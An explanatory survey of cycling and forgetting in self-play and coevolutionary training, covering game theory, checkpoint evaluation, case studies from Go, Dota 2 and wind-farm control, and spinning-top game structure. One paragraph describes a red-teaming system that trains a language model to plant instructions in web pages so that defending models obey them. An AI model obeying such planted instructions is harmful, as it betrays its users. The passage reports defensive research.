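In the disc game, the learner with s = 0.1 first reaches the rim after 463 steps, where its exploitability is 1. The average of its positions so far is only about 0.02 from the centre, which gives the average policy an exploitability of about 0.02. Each step moves the learner by s times its current position, turned through a right angle. The steps add up to the displacement from start to finish, which cannot exceed the width of the disc. The sum of the positions is therefore bounded too, so their average approaches the centre as the number of steps grows.

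Developers who train neural networks normally keep the last network, so the guarantee about averages does not apply to the agent they release. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) gives this as the reason for studying the last iterate, the final policy that training yields, and for pulling it towards a reference policy. Averaging the parameters of the stored networks would not generally solve the problem, because a network halfway between one that plays rock and one that plays scissors need not play each half the time. To use the average policy directly, a developer would have to store the past versions and secretly draw one at random before each game. An opponent who played several games against the same version could work out which one it was facing. Methods that train against the average of past opponents try to get the benefit of the average policy in other ways.

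The average policy over training can also be good while individual policies are bad. Cheung and Piliouras give the example of two political parties whose positions are moderate on average over the years but swing between extremes. Voters live with the current position, not the average. Similarly, someone who plays a self-taught agent faces whichever policy training happened to stop at.

### Coevolving programs and robots in the 1990s

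Researchers ran into cycling long before deep learning, in experiments on coevolution. These experiments evolve two populations against each other, such as predators and prey, and score each individual by its results against the other population. Researchers hoped for an arms race, in which better predators would force the prey to improve, and vice versa.

In the mid-1990s, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller evolved neural-network controllers for simulated pursuers and evaders. A pursuer's score against the current evaders is a poor measure of progress, since the evaders are changing too. A flat score may mean that neither side is improving or that both are improving at the same pace. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Cliff and Miller therefore saved the best individual of every generation and,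 after the run, played each one against the best opponents of all earlier generations. Others adopted the method, including Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack, who used it in 1998 for programs that generate strings of symbols and programs that try to predict them.

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano evolved small neural networks to control two wheeled robots in a square arena 47 cm wide. The predator had a simple camera, and the prey had none but could move twice as fast. A contest ended when the predator touched the prey or after 500 control steps, about 50 seconds on the real robots. The predator scored 1 for a catch, and the prey scored 1 for an escape. Each population had 100 individuals, and the best 20 each produced five offspring with random changes to their network parameters, for 100 generations. Individuals faced the best opponents from the ten previous generations,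 which should have discouraged short cycles. The researchers ran the experiment ten times in a simulator that they had tested against the physical robots.

They then played the best individual of every generation against the best opponent of every generation. In an arms race, predators would usually catch prey from earlier generations, and prey would usually escape from earlier predators. Averaged over the ten runs, performance did not improve over the 100 generations. In the best single run it rose for a while and then suddenly dropped. Later individuals often did badly against opponents from much earlier in the same run. In all ten runs the predators kept losing and rediscovering the same two classes of strategy, one of which was to track the prey and drive at it.

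Nolfi and Floreano explain such loops with two strategies on each side. Predator strategy A1 beats prey strategy B1, so the prey switch to B2, which beats A1. The predators switch to A2, which beats B2, and the prey go back to B1, which beats A2. The predators then return to A1, and the cycle repeats. If each switch takes only a few changes to the network, evolution finds the old strategy again much sooner than it finds a general strategy that would work against both. Because the robots play two different roles, each side's return to an old strategy depends on the other side's return.

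According to Simione and Nolfi (2019), no competitive coevolution experiment up to then, including Cliff and Miller's, had shown long-term progress against opponents in general, and the most common outcome was a cycle in which populations abandoned and rediscovered similar strategies. The experiments used small networks that learned by random mutation, so they are weak evidence of how often modern training cycles. They do show that cycling can arise in a physical task with no explicit rock-paper-scissors structure built in.

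### Finding a cycle in a table of results

Cliff and Miller's method applies directly to self-play. A developer saves checkpoints, copies of the agent at regular intervals, and plays every checkpoint against every other. The results go in a table with newer versions as rows and older ones as columns. If training makes steady progress, each row shows wins against every earlier column, with larger margins against older opponents. If the learner cycles regularly, bands of wins and losses run parallel to the diagonal.

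The disc-game learner with s = 0.1 produces such bands once it circles at the rim. Treating payoffs as win rates in a game without draws, the newest version does as follows against older ones:

| Opponent's age | Payoff per game | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 version | 0.10 | 55% |
| 16 versions | 1.00 | 100% |
| 31 versions | 0.05 | 53% |
| 47 versions | −1.00 | 0% |
| 63 versions | 0.00 | 50% |

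A developer who tested each version only against the previous one would see a win rate of 55% every time, the margin AlphaGo Zero's designers required before replacing their best player. On the Elo scale used in chess, that is a lead of about 35 points. Adding up these leads would credit the agent with about 2,200 points after 63 versions, even though it would be back where it started. The agent would also come out ahead against each of the last 30 versions. Only a test against the versions between 32 and 62 steps back would reveal the problem.

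Adjacent checkpoints are also the hardest to tell apart. After 100 games, a win rate of 55% is only one standard error above 50%. Widely spaced checkpoints give clearer results in fewer games, but if they are exactly one full cycle apart, the agent plays near-copies of itself and every match looks like a draw. Playing every checkpoint against every other avoids this problem, but takes 4,950 separate matches for 100 checkpoints.

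Real tables seldom look as tidy as the disc game's. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, tested how well such tables reveal cycling in coevolving players of rock-paper-scissors, where they knew what to expect. In their first experiment, each player was a set of three probabilities. The two populations cycled regularly, about every 40 generations, and the table showed diagonal bands, which image processing made very clear. In the second, the players were small programs that chose each move according to the opponent's last one. A single mutation could now change behaviour a great deal or not at all, so the populations cycled at irregular intervals, and the table showed a patchwork of rectangles, which the researchers call tartan, instead of bands.

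In their third experiment, Cartlidge and Bullock switched off selection, so that every player had the same chance of reproducing however badly it played. The populations wandered at random, and the table again looked like tartan. The same pattern can therefore come from cycling or from a learner that is not responding to its opponents. They separated the two by recording which moves the best players favoured in each generation. In the cycling runs, one population turned to paper every time the other had turned to rock, but random drift produced no such order. Of 22 plots they found in published work, 10 were tartan, 8 showed progress, 4 showed no progress, and none had regular bands.

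Going beyond the table in this way is harder for a neural network that plays Go or StarCraft, because its strategy does not reduce to three probabilities. A developer can still record features of play, such as the opening or the mix of units, and check whether old patterns return in the same order. Simione and Nolfi distinguish progress against current, past and new opponents. The table, which compares all the checkpoints of a run with one another, measures only the first two, so a policy that beats its whole history may still lose to an opponent from outside it.

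## Forgetting how to beat old opponents

An agent may lose to its own older versions because no policy can beat them all, or because training erased a skill that it could have kept. In either case, a developer can measure the decline by freezing an earlier opponent and tracking the agent's win rate against it. If the rate climbs to 80% and later falls to 40%, the agent has forgotten how to beat that opponent. The cause matters because practice can restore an erased skill but can't produce a policy that beats every opponent at rock-paper-scissors.

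### Forced and unforced forgetting

A learner cannot avoid forgetting how to beat some old opponents if no single policy beats them all. In rock-paper-scissors, any learner's average payoffs against always rock, always paper and always scissors add up to zero, so a learner that beats one or two of the three must lose to another. A learner that has beaten all three at different times must therefore have forgotten how to beat at least one of them.

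Sometimes no single policy can beat both of two opponents. Suppose one opponent always plays rock and the other plays paper or scissors with equal probability. A learner that plays paper with probability p and scissors with probability s scores p − s on average against the first and (s − p)/2 against the second, so any policy that beats one loses to the other. The same is true of any two opponents on directly opposite sides of the centre in the disc game.

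Forgetting is avoidable when a single policy beats all the opponents but the learner fails to find or keep it. This can happen even in rock-paper-scissors. If a learner switches from always playing paper to always playing scissors because its opponent has switched from rock to paper, it loses every game to rock. Playing paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third would have scored an average of a third of a point per game against both opponents. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, one policy beats every opponent in a set exactly when no mixture of those opponents is unexploitable. A policy can therefore beat both rock and paper, but none can beat all of rock, paper and scissors, because an even mixture of the three is unexploitable.

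Forced forgetting reduces an agent's wins, but it never forces the agent to lose on average, because an equilibrium policy at least breaks even against every opponent. In chess and Go, a policy can do this without randomising. So a Go program that plays both colours equally often and loses most of its games to an old version has forgotten something it could, in principle, have kept.

The practical test is to train one policy against both opponents, with the same kind of network and a similar number of games. If it beats both, the forgetting was avoidable. A failure is harder to interpret, because the network may be too small or the training too short. The mix of opponents also affects the result. If half the games are against an opponent that always plays rock and half against one that always plays paper, the best response is to always play paper, which only draws against the second opponent.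 The developer therefore has to keep raising the share of games against whichever opponent the policy does worse against.

### How training overwrites a skill

Neural networks are prone to unforced forgetting because they store many skills in the same parameters. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, and researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. A network with two parameters can show it. The network scores a move as w1x1 + w2x2, where x1 and x2 describe the position, and plays the move when the score is positive. Positions against the old opponent have x = (1, 1) and a correct score of 1, while positions against the new opponent have x = (1, 0) and a correct score of −1.

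After training against the old opponent, the parameters might be (0.5, 0.5), which give the correct score of 1. Training against the new opponent alone then lowers w1 to −1 but does not change w2, because x2 is always 0 in the new positions. The network's score in the old positions is now −0.5, and it no longer plays the right move there. The parameters (−1, 2) would be correct in both cases, but training against the new opponent alone cannot move w2 to 2.

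Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, found forgetting in every kind of deep learning they tested, including reinforcement learning. In a small classification network, forgetting rose abruptly when training switched tasks. They also note that the usual measure, a drop in performance on earlier tasks, rarely separates lost ability from justified adaptation. A falling win rate is ambiguous in the same way, so the test with both opponents is necessary.

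Self-play encourages overwriting because the agent trains mostly on recent games against copies of itself. Many systems learn from a batch of new games and then discard it. Others, following AlphaGo Zero, draw training examples from a replay buffer, a store of recent games. A buffer of 500,000 games in a run of 20 million holds only 2.5% of the total, so a skill that has not come up in those games gets no practice. Once the agent stops playing an opening, its copies stop too, so a larger buffer only delays the loss of the last examples.

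### Early evidence from wrestling, Dota 2 and Go

The experiment that researchers often cite for playing older opponents comes from Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. They trained simulated bodies, a two-legged humanoid and a four-legged "ant", to wrestle by pushing each other over or out of a ring. Four agents of each type learned from different ranges of past opponents. The researchers then matched the agents against one another at 30 points in training, with 800 bouts for each result. Averaged over the other three agents, the results were:

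| Training opponents | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Most recent fifth of versions | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| All versions | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against the latest version gave the fewest wins for both bodies, but the best range of opponents differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing from it, while an untrained ant is still an obstacle in a small ring. They used old opponents because one agent pulled ahead early and the other never recovered when the two trained only against each other's newest versions. They were not trying to prevent forgetting, and the experiment compares agents with one another rather than with their own past, so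 it is only indirect evidence of forgetting.

The advantage was also less clear in other games. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) matched agents that had trained against random past versions with agents that had trained against the latest version. The agents trained on past versions won 50.7% of bouts in RoboSumo, another simulated wrestling game, with a margin of error of 1.3 points. In the board game Gomoku they won 53.8%, with a margin of 3.2 points.

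OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the games against past versions were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent may forget how to handle a wider variety of opponents because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor.

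Their system gave each stored version i a score q_i and drew it with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i). When the agent beat version i, the score fell by 0.01/(N × p_i), where N is the number of stored versions. When the agent lost, the score stayed the same. Dividing by p_i offsets how often version i is drawn, so its score falls by an average of 0.01/N times the agent's win rate against it for each game against a stored version. Versions that the agent beats easily become rare in training, while versions that still beat it remain. But because the rule never raises a score, a version that became rare long ago and that the agent has forgotten how to beat becomes common again only after the other scores have fallen to its level.

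Berner and colleagues report no training run without past opponents, and they say they settled many details of the system without full comparisons. The 20% share is therefore evidence that experienced developers feared forgetting, but it doesn't measure how much forgetting was prevented. DeepMind did compare training schemes for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II agent.

Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go gives more direct evidence. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained one network on about 20 million self-play games and rated its checkpoints in two ways. Elo ratings added up from matches between neighbouring checkpoints rose fairly steadily. Ratings based on each checkpoint's results against an equilibrium mixture of all the checkpoints dropped between training steps 300,000 and 400,000, a loss of strength that the Elo ratings missed. The network's win rate against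 three fixed opponents also swung widely throughout training, though it trended upward.

Tian and colleagues also tracked how well the network read ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones across the board, and the result often depends on a stone far from where the chase began. Human beginners learn to read ladders after a few examples. On a set of 100 ladder positions, the network improved while the learning rate stayed constant, got worse after each cut in the learning rate, and then recovered. It still made mistakes late in training, even with four times as much search per move.

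A player can read ladders correctly without getting worse at anything else, so the network did not have to lose this skill to improve elsewhere. Tian and colleagues suspect that the network memorised particular ladders instead of learning the general pattern, in which case it would need a steady supply of examples to keep the skill. They also suggest that training at low learning rates may need a larger replay buffer, because the games then come from nearly identical versions of the network.

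### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut*, Lees and Matiisen (2026) saw the same problem in Tablut, a historical Nordic board game in which 16 attackers try to capture a king guarded by 8 defenders. During training, their network got worse against its earlier checkpoints. They first rotated the board at random in the training data and doubled the replay buffer from 8 to 16 rounds of self-play. Then they also played 25% of the training games against random past checkpoints. Each step raised the final Elo rating, which reached 1,235 points above an untrained network. They introduced the rotation and the longer buffer together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

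Even in the best run, the defenders' win rate against past checkpoints fell from 70–80% to 52% in the last quarter of training, while the attackers' rose to 86%. The defenders may have forgotten how to beat older attackers, but they were also facing better ones as the pool of opponents changed, and the rules may favour the attacking side. Telling these explanations apart would require testing the defenders against the same frozen attackers throughout training.

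Playing old versions can also make training less efficient. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, training against the current policy did slightly better than training against stored checkpoints. The paper suggests that old checkpoints make mistakes the learner already knows how to punish, so games against them use up limited training time. It allows that the variety might help in a longer run. The badminton agents in *ShuttleArena* (2026) may be an example. Their developers favoured recent opponents for the first 3 million steps, saw progress level off, and then drew most opponents from a wider range of the agent's history.

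Testing against a fixed set of outside opponents can also reveal a loss of skill. In *PillagerBench* (2025), an agent based on a language model played team contests in Minecraft against a copy of itself, and faced a set of built-in opponents every five episodes. In one contest, its average margin against them fell from 3 points ahead to 5.2 behind after 20 episodes. In another, it improved from 8 behind to 1.8 behind after 15. The opponent's strategy has little effect on a team's own objectives in this second contest, so specialising against itself did the agent less damage. The sample was small, with three repetitions and one episode per opponent at each test.

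*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) compared training methods in a simple fighting game, using five runs of 25 million steps per method. To keep old skills, some agents trained against past checkpoints, more often facing the ones that beat them. These agents did better in head-to-head play than agents from every other method. But against new opponents trained specifically to beat each agent, they were not significantly harder to exploit than agents from ordinary self-play.

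One ordinary self-play method briefly learned a special attack that requires holding a button for 60 frames, then stopped using it. No other method learned it. Dropping the attack may have been unforced forgetting or a sensible response to opponents who had learned to avoid it, and how often the method used the attack is not enough to tell which.

### Old and new adversaries on a wind farm

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing opponents in wind-farm control rather than in games. A turbine slows the air behind it, so turning an upstream turbine slightly out of the wind can steer its wake away from the next one and raise the total output. The researchers trained a controller to do this in a simulation of two turbines, and trained an adversary to falsify the sensor readings within set limits.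 The controller's reward was the percentage gain in power over turbines that face the wind, and the adversary's reward was the negative of that.

They tried three training schemes:

- In the "arms race", each new controller trained only against the newest adversary.
- In the scheme with a store, it trained against all earlier adversaries and random sensor noise, each with equal probability.
- In concurrent self-play, one controller and one adversary learned at the same time.

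The arms race clearly caused forgetting. The controller from round 6 could no longer cope with ordinary random noise, and the one from round 9 could no longer cope with honest readings. Performance with honest readings was lowest at round 4 and recovered after round 6. The controllers trained against the store did best with honest readings in nearly every round, which suggests that most of the arms race's losses there were avoidable. But they too forgot how to handle honest readings after round 8, while the concurrent controller got worse at it early on, then recovered and kept the ability.

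Yet the arms race also produced the most robust controller. Quick and colleagues took the best controller and the strongest adversary from each scheme, added a controller trained only with random noise, and tested every pairing in five standard wind conditions. In their worst pairings, the arms-race controller still produced 7.9% more power than turbines facing the wind, while the noise-trained controller lost 39%.

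One reason may be that the store divided a fixed amount of practice among more and more adversaries. Each round lasted 250,000 steps, so with nine adversaries in the store, each supplied only about 28,000. Picking the best controller also matters, because a scheme whose results swing up and down offers more peaks to choose from. The winner came from round 7 of the arms race, but the last arms-race controller failed with honest readings. Quick and colleagues warn that results vary a great deal between training runs and that a repeat would almost certainly come out differently. Their study is therefore good evidence that forgetting occurs, but weak evidence about which scheme is best.

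### Recognising the opponent

A policy might avoid forced forgetting by identifying its opponent and adapting to it. This is impossible in a single round of rock-paper-scissors, but Zhang and colleagues note that strategies in a repeated game can depend on everything that has happened so far. Over 100 rounds, a player could choose its first move at random and then always play the move that beats the opponent's last one. This one policy would win at least 99 rounds against an opponent that always plays rock, always plays paper or always plays scissors.

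This works only because the three opponents never change. The recogniser loses every round after the first against an opponent who knows the rule and plays rock, scissors, paper in rotation. The 100-round contest is also a symmetric zero-sum game, in which any predictable way of responding has a counter, and a player who chooses moves uniformly at random in every round still cannot be beaten on average. Recognition therefore removes forced forgetting among opponents whose moves reveal their strategy, but it cannot produce a policy that beats everyone.

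The policy must also be able to identify its opponent in time. Suppose two Go players open identically, but one later blunders if the policy plays move A and the other if it plays move B. The policy has to choose between A and B before it can tell the players apart. An opponent may also disguise itself on purpose. The wind-farm adversary could falsify the wind direction by up to 10 degrees when the true direction varied by only 6, so its false readings could easily look like accurate readings of a different wind direction.

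Some agents cannot recognise an opponent because they have no memory of its earlier behaviour. The network that McDonald and colleagues trained to play a fighting game took in only the current state of the game. Their agents became less likely to attack an opponent that stood still, even though such an opponent is easy to spot after a few seconds. OpenAI Five's network had a memory, so it could in principle adapt during a match.

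An agent can recognize its opponent most easily when it can test that opponent without penalty. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system that trains one language model to find attacks on others. The attacker tries to plant instructions in material such as web pages so that the defending model obeys them. It can try attacks on the defender before submitting one, and only the submitted attack counts. Wallace and colleagues trained one attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for each defender against the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, so the single policy had learned different responses to different opponents.

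In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker and a defender together, then tested attacker checkpoints against defender checkpoints from the whole run. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, including the early ones. When only the attacker trained, it did well mainly against the defender it had practised on. The experiments do not separate the effect of trying out attacks from the effects of facing varied opponents or starting with a capable language model, but they show that long self-play need not cause forgetting.

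Recognising an opponent also helps only if the policy still has a good reply, and training can overwrite that reply like any other skill. Remembering how to beat every old opponent does not prepare an agent for a new one either. Go programs that kept their defences against known attacks have still lost to new ones.

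## The spinning-top picture of real games

How many old opponents an agent must keep practising against depends on how many styles of play at its own level beat one another in cycles. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) described how this varies with skill in the competitive games people play, from tic-tac-toe and Go to StarCraft II. They represented all of a game's strategies as a solid shape. A strategy's height is its skill, the part of its results that a rating can capture, and the width at that height is the amount of non-transitivity among strategies of about the same skill. They hypothesised that real games look like a spinning top, widest at middling skill and narrow at the top and bottom.

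Czarnecki and colleagues base the spinning-top shape on what makes a game worth playing. People stay with a game if practice makes them better, so it needs a long vertical axis of skill. They also want a choice of styles, such as the many chess openings, each of which does well against some of the others. Czarnecki and colleagues expect the shape to narrow toward the top because strong players can cope with most styles, so style matters less as players improve. It also narrows at the bottom, because careless players sometimes win by accident and few strategies lose almost every game.

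If the picture is right, self-play should have most trouble with cycles in the middle of training and less as the agent becomes strong.

### Long cycles in ordinary games

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that many ordinary games contain very long cycles. Their proof depends on how much two players can tell each other through their moves. A game is n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information while a win and a loss are both still possible. A player who chooses freely between two moves sends one bit, and one who chooses among eight sends three.

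Take any table of wins, draws and losses among 2^n players (rounded down to a whole number) in which A's win over B is always B's loss to A. The theorem guarantees that an n-bit communicative game contains 2^n pure strategies whose results against one another match the table exactly. The proof constructs them:

1. Give each strategy a number and write it in binary, which takes n bits.
2. Have each strategy use its early moves to spell out its own number while it reads its opponent's.
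3. Have each strategy look up the result for that pair in its own copy of the table.
4. Have both follow the first sequence of moves, in an order fixed beforehand, that leads to this result. The loser cooperates.

The table can make strategy 1 beat strategy 2, strategy 2 beat strategy 3, and so on until the last strategy beats strategy 1, so that all 2^n strategies form a single cycle.

Czarnecki and colleagues calculate that tic-tac-toe is 5.58-bit communicative. Since 2^5.58 is a little under 48, any such table with 47 rows and 47 columns gives the results among some set of 47 tic-tac-toe strategies. Go is at least 1,000-bit communicative. A player can fill 180 points on one half of the board in 180! different orders, enough to send more than 1,000 bits, and can still lose at any time by resigning. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies, a number with 302 digits.

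These policies are contrived, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a policy that plays Go by spelling out a code number and resigning on cue. The theorem also doesn't determine how strong the policies are. Against an opponent that doesn't use the code, a member of the cycle can play as well as its designer likes, so it could beat almost every player in the world and still lose every game to another member. The construction therefore allows cycles among the strongest players as well as at middling skill. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove the spinning-top shape, and they rely on experiments for that.

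### Layered games

To connect the shape with learning, Czarnecki and colleagues define an idealised version of it. In a layered game, the strategies split into groups, called layers, and every strategy in a layer beats every strategy in all the layers below. From the top down, the layers get wider and then narrower. Any cycle must stay inside one layer. Every finite game fits the definition trivially, because all its strategies can go into a single layer. A monotonic game in which all ratings differ can be split into layers of one strategy each.

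Their learning result concerns fictitious play, in which an agent trains against a mixture of past opponents. In the fixed-memory version, the learner keeps a population of limited size, and at each step it adds a strategy that beats every current member and drops the oldest. The theorem guarantees that this process reaches the top of a layered game if the population is at least as large as the strongest layer it occupies. If the whole population is still below the widest layer, it must be at least as large as the widest layer.

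Suppose the strongest member of a population of 40 is in layer 5, which contains 40 strategies and lies above the widest layer. A newcomer has to beat that member, so it comes from layer 5 or higher. It cannot copy a current member, because copies draw with each other. After 40 replacements, every member comes from layer 5 or higher. If none comes from a higher layer, the population now holds all 40 strategies in layer 5. The next newcomer must beat all of them, so it comes from layer 4 or higher. Layer 4 is no wider than layer 5, so the same argument applies again, and the population climbs until it reaches the top layer.

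Naive self-play has a population of one, so it can circle inside any layer that contains a cycle. The theorem gives a population size that is sufficient but may be larger than necessary. For a layer consisting of rock, paper and scissors, that size is three, but two members are enough because none of the three moves beats both of the others.

### Nash clusters

Few real games split into perfect layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues use a looser grouping. They find a Nash equilibrium of the game and put every strategy it uses into the first cluster. They remove those strategies, find an equilibrium of what is left, and repeat until no strategies remain. When a game has several equilibria, they take the one that spreads its probability most evenly, which is always unique. They use the size of each cluster as the width of the game at that height.

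Rock-paper-scissors with an unbeatable fourth move has two clusters, the first containing only the fourth move and the second containing the other three. In the earlier worked example, A beats B by 0.5, B beats C by 0.5 and A beats C by 0.1, so each agent forms its own cluster. If A loses to C by 0.1 instead, this small change puts all three agents in a single cluster, whose equilibrium plays A 45% of the time, B 9% and C 45%.

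A slightly larger game, the open version of rock-paper-scissors in which the second player sees the first player's move, shows the whole shape. Let each pair of players meet twice, once in each order, and average the two results. A strategy consists of an opening move and a reply to each of the three possible openings, which makes 3 × 27 = 81 strategies. Each reply wins, draws or loses, so a strategy's replies can be scored from +3 (all win) to −3 (all lose). The clusters follow this score exactly:

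| Cluster | Reply score | Average payoff against all 81 | Number of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 2 | +2 | 0.33 | 9 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.17 | 18 |
| 6 | −2 | −0.33 | 9 |
| 7 | −3 | −0.50 | 3 |

The spinning-top shape here comes from counting alone. There is one way to get all three replies right and one way to get all three wrong, but seven ways to score zero.

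Cluster size, however, is only a rough measure of cycling. The top cluster has a width of three but no cycles, because its three strategies always draw with one another. The second cluster contains cycles. Each member's replies win against two of the three possible opening moves and draw against the third, so it is weak against that move. For example, strategy A opens with rock and is weak against scissors, B opens with paper and is weak against rock, and C opens with scissors and is weak against paper. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each opens with the move that the next is weak against.

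Clusters are also ordered only on average. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if one player mixes strategies from one cluster and the other mixes strategies from a later cluster, the first player can at least break even. An individual strategy can still beat one from an earlier cluster. For example, strategy D opens with scissors, beats an opening of rock and loses to the other two openings. D is in the fifth cluster, but it beats A, which is in the second. D draws the game it opens because scissors is A's weak spot, and it wins the return game because A opens with rock.

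Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that if a population contains every member of a cluster, any newcomer that beats the whole population must come from a stronger cluster. If all the stronger clusters are removed, some mixture of the full cluster's members is an equilibrium of the strategies that remain. A newcomer from among these strategies that beat the whole population would beat every strategy in the mixture, and therefore the mixture itself. This is impossible because none of the remaining strategies can win on average against their equilibrium.

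The guarantee applies only if such a newcomer exists. In a layered game, any strategy from a higher layer will do. But in the open version of rock-paper-scissors, no strategy beats all nine members of the second cluster. Even a top strategy beats only the three that are weak against its opening and draws with the other six, so a learner required to beat every member would get stuck there.

### Experiments with sampled agents

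Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 pure strategies, too many to list. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore sampled about 2,000 strategies per game and kept roughly 1,000 after removing duplicates. Their agents used either alpha-beta search, which looks a set number of moves ahead and assumes that both sides play their best, or Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a move by simulating many continuations. The researchers varied alpha-beta's search depth and the number of Monte Carlo simulations to get agents of different strengths, and they varied the random seeds to get agents that played differently at the same strength. They also included alpha-beta agents that tried to lose, in order to fill the bottom of the spinning top.

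The games included tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For StarCraft II, the researchers used agents from AlphaStar's training. In each game they measured the payoff between every pair of agents, computed the Nash clusters, and plotted cluster size against strength. As expected, the largest clusters in the real games were at middling strength.

They then tested how population size affects learning. The population started with the weakest strategies in the sample. At each step, a strategy that beat the current population on average replaced the oldest member. In games with a spinning-top profile, only populations above a critical size reached the top, and games with larger clusters needed larger populations. The theorems use a stricter rule, under which a newcomer must beat every member. A newcomer can beat the average of a full cluster and still lose to the cluster's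 equilibrium mixture, which may give its members very unequal weights. The experiments therefore support the idea behind the theorems but do not test them directly.

Some constructed games lack the spinning-top shape. The Elo game has no cycles, so a population of one is enough. The disc game is purely cyclic, so a population of any size has no overall improvement to make. Blotto, in which two players each divide a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields, is also mainly cyclic. Bertrand and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the spinning-top paper, later analysed the same payoff tables by splitting them into disc games. The main component was transitive for Go and AlphaStar but cyclic for Blotto and Kuhn poker, a tiny card game.

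### Human chess and Xiangqi

All these agents were programs. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play, partly because earlier work had found that chess programs with limited search depth imitate weak human players poorly. They collected more than a billion game records from two chess websites, Lichess and FICS. They used 120,000 Lichess games per month, or 1.44 million per year, to weight all months equally.

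A human player's full strategy is unknown, so Sanjaya and colleagues sorted players into narrow bands of Elo rating and treated each band as one strategy. To calculate the payoff between two bands, they scored a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, averaged the scores for each colour assignment, and then averaged the two results. If a pair of bands had no games with a given colour assignment, they used the result that Elo ratings predict.

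Sanjaya and colleagues measured width by the size of the Nash clusters and by the number of three-way cycles that pass through each rating band. Both measures peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020 on Lichess, and in the 2019 games from FICS. They also repeated the population experiment, choosing the weakest strategy whenever several qualified as the newcomer. Training converged with populations of 50 or more, and the clusters were never much larger than 50. They note that the smallest workable population need not equal the largest cluster, because a population that holds one full cluster forces the next newcomer to be stronger but may never hold the next cluster in full.

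*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to Xiangqi (Chinese chess), using more than 10,000 games from the website PlayOK. It also found the widest clusters at middle ratings, and the most three-way cycles among rating bands that won between 40% and 60% of the time.

There are good reasons to doubt that these cycles are real, but later researchers have treated such findings as settled. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), for example, cites the chess study as evidence that human results violate transitivity.

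A rating band averages over thousands of players, so individual styles largely cancel out. The comparison is then between, say, players rated about 1500 and players rated about 1520, and the higher band should average about 0.06 per game. A single result typically differs from the average by almost 1, so it takes around 300 games for the standard error to fall to 0.06. With fewer games, the weaker band will often come out ahead by chance, and each reversal can create cycles. The cycle count also doesn't depend on the margin, so an average of 0.001 counts as a full win.

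The method could also produce a spinning top from games with no real cycles. Most players have middling ratings, so most pairs of bands there have real results, which are noisy and can form cycles by chance. At the extremes, more pairs have no games, and the gaps are filled with Elo predictions, which can never form a cycle. Sanjaya and colleagues note that the shape is widest at the most common ratings, and suggest that players may get stuck there partly because there are so many counter-strategies. But the overlap fits the statistical explanation equally well. Simulating games from a pure Elo model, with the same number of games for each pair of bands, would show whether the same bulge appears. Czarnecki and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale and found that adding noise to the payoffs of an Elo game enlarges its clusters.

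The problem is worse for Xiangqi. If Li and colleagues had used 50 bands, 10,000 games would average only about eight per pair. Their printed formula for filling gaps uses half of each band's width instead of its midpoint, which would make every empty pair a draw if the bands were equally wide. The formula is probably misprinted, since the rest of the procedure follows the chess study.

Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style Xiangqi program, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63% and at least 100 games per pairing. With 100 games, 54% is less than one standard error above 50%, so the true win rate in that pairing could be 50% or lower, in which case there would be no cycle.

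The height axis has a weakness too, because in a game with cycles a player's long-run Elo rating depends on who plays whom. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that this happens whenever the log-odds of winning are not exactly differences of ratings. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C 55% of the time. If the only games are A against B and B against C, A's rating settles 2.20 above C's in log-odds. If the only games are A against C and B against C, A settles 0.20 above C and B settles 1.10 above C, so B ranks above A despite usually losing to A. Websites mostly pair people with similar ratings, so their schedules are far from even. Sanjaya and colleagues found the same shape when they replaced Elo with each cluster's win rate, which makes it less likely that the ratings alone created the shape.

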